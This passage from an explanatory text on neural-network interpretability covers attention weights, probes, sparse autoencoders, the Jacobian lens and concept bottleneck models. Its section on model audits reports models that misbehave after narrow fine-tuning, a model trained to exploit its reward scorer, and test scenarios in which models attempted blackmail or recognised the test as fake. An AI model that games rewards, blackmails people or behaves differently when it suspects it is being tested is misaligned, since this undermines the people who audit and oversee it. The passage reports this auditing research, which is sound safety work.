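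For larger changes, the user can run the model on the changed inputs. A refused applicant needs one extra run to find out whether earning 4,000 more would get her approved. Broader questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that if a fairly smooth model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect the reaction over 90% of the time, without false alarms.

Running a model on changed inputs shows how it responds to them, but its outputs may be arbitrary if those inputs look nothing like its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore considers an attribution faithful only if its scores predict how changing the inputs affects the model's output, and if training has prepared the model for changes of that kind.

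### Attention weights

An attention layer combines information from different words. The network turns each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$ and a relevance score $s_t$, converts the scores into weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to 1, and passes on the weighted sum $c$:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad c=\sum_t\alpha_th_t$$

Two words with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The model uses these weights to make its prediction, which depends on $c$. But training adjusts the weights only to make predictions accurate, not to explain them.

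A large weight doesn't prove that a word mattered. Suppose each $h_t$ is a single number. If $h_t=-1$ for both words, the weighted sum is −1 whatever the weights. If the values are −3 and 1, the sum is −2.52, and swapping the weights changes it to 0.52. Each vector also mixes information from several words. In an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, the vector for "film" may include the effect of "terrible" before it.

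### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they deleted the word. In networks that read each text in both directions, the rank correlation on film reviews (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. In networks that didn't mix information between words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65, which suggests that mixing causes much of the disagreement.

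They then kept the rest of each trained network fixed and changed its attention weights. For one negative review, the network gave most weight to "waste", but moving the weight to "was" left the prediction at 0.01. In the text-classification tasks, they could often find almost completely different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic from hospital notes, probably because a few words in those notes were decisive.

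In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but object to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text without showing that any single trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

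For the other tasks, they trained new networks to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that looked at every word in isolation. If the alternative weights were equally good explanations, they should have been equally useful there. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores:

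| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly identify useful words. The alternative weights usually don't, except for Anaemia, perhaps because they stayed closer to the originals there. But a word can be useful to another network without being the reason for this network's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the existence of alternatives should give pause to anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. The two papers are therefore compatible, since attention can suggest which words are informative without establishing why the network made its prediction.

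*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the wider dispute as unlikely to be resolved soon, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls it contested. The 2026 paper points out that most of the earlier evidence comes from text classifiers. It argues for direct tests on models that generate text, in which researchers shift the attention and check whether the output changes as predicted. Attention is also harder to interpret in these models because there is more of it. The 2019 classifiers had one set of weights per text, while a small language model such as Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers with 24 sets each, or 672 sets for every word it produces.

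## Inspecting the features a neural network has learned

Researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it produces between its input and its output, to find out what it has computed from the input. For example, they might check whether a network that reads a loan applicant's letter has detected that she is self-employed. A heat map of gradients or attention weights over the letter can't show this, because it only ranks the inputs.

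### Why the weights cannot be read directly

In a scorecard, each weight multiplies one variable and the result goes straight into the score. A neural network instead passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function such as the ReLU. Suppose one unit in a small lending network computes

$$h=\text{ReLU}(0.4\times\text{income}-0.6\times\text{missed payments})$$

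and the network adds $h$ to the applicant's score. If we double both weights and have the network add only $h/2$, every score stays the same, but the weight on income is now 0.8. If the network subtracted $h$ instead, the original weight of 0.4 would count *against* high earners. Income may also feed hundreds of other units, so no single weight describes its effect.

Units are hard to interpret too, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied a possible reason, called superposition. A network can represent more learned features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own combination of activations. Two units are enough for three features:

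| Learned feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure a feature, later layers can multiply the two activations by the feature's two numbers, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero. A legal text produces activations of $(1,0)$, which give 1 for legal text and 0 for the other two features. A French legal text produces $(0.5,\,0.87)$, which gives 0.5 for each of the two correct features and 0 for sport. But a French legal text about sport produces $(0,0)$, which gives 0 for all three features. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. The first unit's activation alone is a mixture of all three features.

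### Examples that activate a unit

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many images or texts through the network and collect those that activate it most. If a unit's top twenty images all show dogs, a researcher might label it "dogs". For images, software can also start from noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the unit's activation.

The examples that activate a unit most strongly can be misleading because they leave out everything that activates it moderately. They also depend on the dataset. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found units in the language model BERT whose top sentences followed one clear pattern in one dataset and a different clear pattern in another.

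A unit's label should predict its activations on new examples. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a label for each of 307,200 units inside the layers of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the unit's activations on other text. Only a little over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. If a probe can identify nouns with 97% accuracy, the activations must contain information that helps to identify nouns. But the probe might have learned to identify nouns largely through its own training, rather than by picking up a distinction the network already makes.

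John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested this in 2019 with control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always have tag 17. The network had never seen these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, and compared accuracy on these random tags with accuracy on real parts of speech:

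| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The control task also affected the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6%, but the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task was larger, at 31.4 points.

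### Presence and use

Even a probe that passes this test shows only that information is present. Suppose one unit in the bank's network copies the applicant's age, but every weight leading out of that unit is zero. A probe could read her age perfectly from that unit, even though the unit has no effect on her score. To find out whether the network uses the information, someone has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

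In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied a method they call amnesic probing to BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used from BERT's activations. They repeated both steps on what was left until a linear probe could do no better than guessing. They then measured how well BERT could still identify words in its input.

A probe could tell with about 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Another probe identified broad parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut BERT's accuracy to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech directions specifically. Probes could read both properties easily, but only part of speech seemed to matter for predicting words.

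Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still have used phrase boundaries that it stored nonlinearly. It can also remove other information that lies in the same directions, which would exaggerate the importance of parts of speech.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder computes the strength $z_j$ of each entry, and its decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

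$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j z_j\,d_j+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping the strengths small:

$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

The second term is the lasso's penalty, applied to activations instead of weights. In the two-unit example, a French text produces $(-0.5,\,0.87)$. A dictionary that contains the French direction reconstructs this with a single entry of strength 1. A dictionary that contains only the separate units' directions needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the dictionary with the French direction. As in the lasso, the penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small. Many newer SAEs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ largest entries, a design called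 TopK.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model with 2,304 activations per word at each layer. Their dictionaries had 73,728 entries, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs a network's activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues consider this error a basic limitation, since the SAE's features describe an approximation of the activations.

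### One feature from activation to intervention

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million entries. One entry was most active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and was also active on photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE had been trained only on text. The researchers looked at these examples and labeled the entry "Golden Gate Bridge".

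Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini this description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it predict which ones did. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

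To test what a feature does, researchers change its strength from $z_j$ to some other value $c$ and let the network continue from the altered activations:

$$x'=x+(c-z_j)\,d_j$$

When the Anthropic researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal strength, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This proves that the feature can drive the output. But the feature is never that strong in ordinary use, so the result doesn't show how much Claude relies on it when someone asks about San Francisco. A better test of that is to set the feature to zero or swap it for another feature at normal strength.

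### Training the autoencoder again

If SAEs found the features that a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of one SAE with those of another to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

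Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, and found that they shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 entries each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. They also trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

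Features that appeared in only one SAE had worse labels on average, but some had very good ones. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. So if a researcher trains one SAE and finds no feature for some concept, the network may still represent that concept.

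The overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs trained with the penalty above, had found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with this penalty were more stable than TopK ones. The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries.

One reply is that the features that change are mostly unimportant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE. They found that stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

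They also argue that unstable features can be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose some activations fill a plane evenly in all directions. One SAE might describe the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from the nearest one in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count no features as shared, even though both SAEs have found the same plane. This supports using SAEs to find where information lies, but not treating each feature as a separate thing that the network represents.

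### Networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several random versions of those models. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number while preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix. As a control, they ran the trained network on inputs in which they replaced every word with random noise, drawn anew for each occurrence.

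A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used those labels to judge where each feature was active. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, and an earlier study of a one-layer network also found a clear difference.

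A network with random weights can produce features that are easy to label because its inputs already have structure. Every occurrence of "Tuesday" enters the network as the same vector, and random layers turn identical vectors into similar activations. An SAE can then find a "Tuesday" feature even though the network was never trained.

Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random networks differed in a way the scores had not captured, which was how many different words activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, most features responded to only one word or a few, at every depth. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well find meaningful features in trained networks, but their result shows that a high average label score is not evidence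 that they do.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

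When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs found almost none, yet still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance without finding the right features.

On Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true features, they compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions. The first column of the table shows the share of variance explained. The second measures how well changing SAE features edits the model's answers, for example whether it can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The two columns come from different SAE designs.

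| What the SAE could learn | Reconstruction | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions only near their random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Everything except the directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Everything except the encoder's weights | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version whose directions stayed near their random start also had a label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

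But "near" is a loose restriction. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by up to 37°. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given target, and turning it 37° towards the target raises the cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6. These directions could therefore learn a lot. The versions with completely fixed parts are a fairer random baseline, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

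The evidence is stronger for the test in which a single SAE feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. In one comparison, the normal SAE and the one with fixed random directions both had an accuracy of 0.70. The test first picks the feature that best separates the training examples, and with 73,728 candidates, some will do well by chance. Freedman's noise variables passed their tests for the same reason.

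### Comparison with simpler methods

A feature can be real but less useful than a simpler tool. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. They focused on conditions where SAEs ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary probes and choosing the best probe for each dataset did not consistently improve results.

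In the same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which tests how well methods detect a concept in text and how well they steer a model towards it. One of the simplest methods takes the average activation for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. Detection is scored by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, and steering is scored from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
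|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |

SAEs did poorly in these tests even though Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of SAE features. Part of the failure came from those labels. When they chose the feature using labelled examples instead, detection rose to 0.92.

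Dana Arad and colleagues found something similar for steering. Within a single SAE, the features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that make the model write about it. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three and made SAEs perform nearly as well as methods trained on labelled examples.

Kenny Peng and colleagues also defend SAEs by arguing that these benchmarks test the wrong task. If someone already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe is the natural choice. An SAE is for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and neither benchmark tests this. That seems to me to describe the comparison's limits correctly, but it makes the reliability of the labels more important, because there may be no independent check on a concept that nobody expected.

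### Several accounts of one network

Even a successful intervention may not single out one explanation. Take the loans on which borrowers default when either their pay or their repayments are monthly, but not both. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 for monthly pay and monthly repayments, and suppose that a small network averages two halves:

| $a$ | $b$ | $\text{ReLU}(a-b)+\text{ReLU}(b-a)$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | Average |
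|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first half of the network checks for "monthly pay without monthly repayments" or the reverse. The second checks for "at least one, but not both". If the network predicts default whenever the average of the two halves' outputs is above 0.25, either half alone produces the same predictions as the whole network. A researcher who deletes the second half may therefore conclude that the first half is the whole explanation, while another who deletes the first half could conclude that the second is. Leave-one-covariate-out importance has the same problem with two identical income columns.

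In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed how common it can be for several explanations to fit the same network. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network that computed exclusive-or had 85 different parts that could each compute the function perfectly alone. On average, each part could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways. Searching the network for a proposed algorithm didn't resolve the ambiguity, because several algorithms matched, and one algorithm could match in several places.

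This ambiguity exists within one network, so it is separate from the disagreement between separately trained models. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAEs as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features "truly used" by the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct an error, but an auditor who wants to know the one reason for a decision has a harder problem.

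### Swapping a spider for an ant

Some of the strongest recent evidence that researchers can read and change a network's intermediate steps comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They study Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients instead of an SAE. For each layer $\ell$, it computes

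$$J_\ell=E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer activation vector at the same or a later position. The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn final activations into word scores gives one direction per word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point.

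The researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and Claude answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens ranked it highly in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how far the activations extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions. When they swapped these two amounts and left the rest of the activations unchanged, Claude's answer changed to 6.

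They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fitted the new one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the "ant" direction simply contained some of the answer "6", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

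Another experiment distinguishes what a single direction contains from what the model uses. The researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They split each probe's direction into a part made of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the word part at its normal value. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance could therefore still miss much of what matters for a task like this.

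The same information can also be present in several tasks but affect the output in only some of them. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made Claude identify the language as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude kept writing in fluent Spanish even after the swap. According to Anthropic, suppressing these word directions in general left Claude able to interact normally but without its higher-order cognitive functions.

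But the swaps often fail. In a test with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

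Anthropic built both the models and the method, so independent replication matters. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports a replication in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, although some effects were weaker. On some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the timing evidence was less clear there.

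### Learned features in model audits

AI companies use these methods to look for behaviour that a model's answers don't reveal. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to study why training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers made it behave badly in general. They found a feature associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model misbehave less.

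Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to similar problems. When Claude received fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", whether or not Claude's answer mentioned them. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of its scoring system. Nanda found both cases impressive because the words pointed to explanations that an investigator might not have considered. He cautions that deliberately trained models may represent their narrow training topic more than ordinary models do.

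The causal evidence in these audits is less clear than in the spider example. In one test scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that Claude had recognised the situation as a test. An earlier version of the scenario had led models to attempt blackmail. Removing the directions associated with these words could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. Nanda points out that the removal may also stop Claude from *writing* that the situation looks fake. This alone could change its behaviour, regardless of what it had represented internally, because its later words depend on its earlier ones. He still expects some real effect, because Claude did not attempt blackmail even in the original runs where it never mentioned a test.

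Anthropic also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. In Nanda's reading, the lens did moderately better than SAEs in some settings but much worse at detecting reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. He regards SAEs and the lens as similarly useful and flawed, and expects the lens to produce many false positives. An auditor who sees "fake" in the lens has reason to investigate further, for example by changing the details that make the scenario look artificial and checking whether the model behaves differently.

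## Neural networks designed to be interpretable

Probes, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens are applied to a finished network, which was not trained to compute in terms that people have names for. Designers can instead fix the form of the explanation before training, as they do with an additive model. The simplest way to do this with a neural network is to keep the additive model's sum and learn each variable's curve with a small network that takes only that variable as input. Gao and colleagues list several such designs. These designs suit a table with thirty columns but not an X-ray, because a single pixel has no meaning that a curve could show. For images and text, designers can make the network compute named concepts as an intermediate step.

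### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts that a network's prediction must pass through. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though a few specialised models had used it since 2009. Koh's team tested it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and on identifying bird species.

One part of the network, $\phi$, turns the X-ray $x$ into concept values such as "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint". Another part, $\psi$, predicts the grade from those values alone. If $\psi$ is a weighted sum, a doctor can read it like a scorecard. Suppose it is

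$$\text{grade}=0.5+2\times\text{bone spurs}+1\times\text{narrowed joint}$$

and the network gives one X-ray 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.1 for a narrowed joint. The grade is $0.5+1.8+0.1=2.4$. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is only a shadow can set that value to 0, and the grade falls to 0.6. This corrects one prediction without retraining, but the network will probably make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray.

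Training needs concept labels $c$ for every X-ray as well as the correct grade $y$, and it uses two losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{grade}}\big(\psi(\phi(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}\big(\phi(x),\,c\big)$$

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes the three training procedures that Koh and colleagues proposed. Joint training minimizes both losses together. Sequential training fits $\phi$ first, then trains $\psi$ on its predictions. Independent training trains $\psi$ on the true concept labels, so $\psi$ receives the output of $\phi$ only once the finished model is in use.

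The explanation covers only the step from concepts to grade. A doctor can see that bone spurs raised the grade by 1.8, but she can't see what in the image $\phi$ classified as a spur, because $\phi$ is an ordinary neural network.

Checking concepts also takes a doctor's time. Koh and colleagues corrected randomly chosen concepts, while *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares methods for choosing which concepts to ask a person about. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another variant that models the correlations between concepts, so if the radiologist rules out bone spurs, the model can also lower its estimate for related concepts.

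### Concept leakage

A concept value can carry information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose the hospital labelled only bone spurs, but the grade also depends on whether the joint is narrowed. Joint training could then produce this model:

| Patient | Value for "bone spurs", $c$ | Grade, $5c-1.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| No spurs | 0.35 | 0 |
| Spurs, normal joint | 0.75 | 2 |
| Spurs, narrowed joint | 0.95 | 3 |

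Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the network detects bone spurs with 100% accuracy. But $\psi$ also uses the difference between 0.75 and 0.95 as information about the joint. If a doctor confirms that the second patient has spurs and sets the value to 1, her correction is true but makes the prediction worse, changing the grade from 2, which was right, to 3.25.

Researchers use the term concept leakage when a concept in a network encodes information beyond what its name describes. Leakage can affect the reasons given for a decision as well as people's corrections to the concepts. If a lender's network had a concept named "stable career" that also encoded age, a refused applicant could receive a reason that was numerically exact but didn't mention her age.

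Independent training stops $\psi$ from learning such a code, because the true labels are only 0 and 1, but it lowers accuracy, since $\psi$ then can't distinguish the last two patients. A larger $\lambda$ also discourages leakage, by pushing both values towards 1.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. But it used post-hoc methods, which can themselves misdescribe a network.

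Another remedy is to accept that the list of concepts is incomplete and give all other information a separate path to the output. This removes the main reason for leakage, but the network may then ignore the named concepts. Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, whose training is meant to remove concept information from the separate path so that it can't replace the named concepts.

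### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, used both kinds of path in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company built and tested it. Guide Labs offers the model through its product Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in the results. All the figures below are its own measurements, but it has released the model, so outside researchers can check them.

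Guide Labs needed to label the training text with concepts, but no suitable list of concepts existed. It had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, most about 150 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This produced 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and a language model named the remaining groups. The final list has 33,732 concepts, mostly topics but also tones of voice and references to demographic groups. A smaller network then assigned concepts to all 11 billion passages in the training data.

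Those labels are noisy. On new passages, a language model acting as judge gave the assigned concepts an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". The labels also don't show which word expresses a concept, so training combines the strengths $k_t$ predicted at each position $t$:

$$k_{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

Strengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give $1-0.9\times0.9\times0.1=0.92$. One clear mention is therefore enough to match the label.

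The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores each possible token. It splits the network's last activation vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Here $K_i$ is the direction of a named concept and $k_i$ is its strength. $U_j$ and $u_j$ are the directions and strengths of about 101,000 further concepts that have no labels in the training data. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that these concepts don't account for. The score of a token $y$ is the product of $h$ with that token's direction $W_y$, so it is also a sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any score.

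Suppose activation vectors have only two numbers, and the direction for the word "loan" is $(2,1)$:

| Part | Strength | Direction | Contribution to the score of "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banking" | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | 2.0 |
| "Gardening" | 0.2 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | 0.6 |
| Residual | 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Total | | (1.1, 0.7) | 2.9 |

Setting "banking" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by exactly 2.0. The effect on the probability also depends on how much "banking" adds to the scores of other words. If it added 2.0 to every word's score, it would not change any word's probability.

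In ordinary use the three parts add up exactly to $h$, so Steerling's output is the same as if the software skipped the concept layer. We could get an equally exact sum from any finished network by choosing 33,732 random directions and calling the remainder a residual.

Training gives the split its meaning. The labels tie each $K_i$ to a concept, and randomly removing part of the residual forces the model to predict without relying on it. Early in training, the software also replaces the predicted strengths with the labels to limit leakage. It phases this out, so by the end the final step receives only predicted strengths, and leakage can develop. None of Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics directly measures leakage into the named concepts.

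The sum also explains only the last step, as in any concept bottleneck. It doesn't show how the billions of weights before the concept layer produced 0.8 for "banking".

### Why masking makes removal a fair test

Blanking out a word has the same problem as greying out part of a photograph. An ordinary language model was never trained on text with blanked-out words, so its output may be arbitrary.

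Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in gaps. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token and has the model predict them from the rest. The model therefore meets texts with missing words constantly and learns what to predict when a word is unknown. The importance of token $i$ for output $y$ is then

$$\alpha_i=\text{score}_y(x)-\text{score}_y(x\text{ with token }i\text{ masked})$$

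If "refused" has a score of 4.0 after "She missed two payments, so the bank" and the score falls to 1.5 when a mask replaces "missed", the importance of "missed" is the difference, 2.5. Guide Labs kept masking the user's words during instruction tuning so that questions with masked words would still resemble the model's training data.

Masking can still give an important phrase a score of zero if the same information appears elsewhere in the text, as with the two identical income columns.

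Steerling's own explanations use integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Training used either the mask or a real token, never a blend of the two, although Guide Labs argues that it covered the whole path from the mask to the real word. Masking the word outright is a better-supported test because it uses only the kinds of input that occurred in training.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

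*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two requirements for a faithful attribution, agreement and validity, and adds three more conditions for inherent interpretability. A model meets all five for a particular kind of explanation, not as a whole.

- *Nativeness.* The parts named in the explanation belong to the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement.* If someone changes those parts, the predicted change $\hat\Delta$ in a score and the real change $\Delta$ satisfy $|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$ for some stated tolerance $\xi$.
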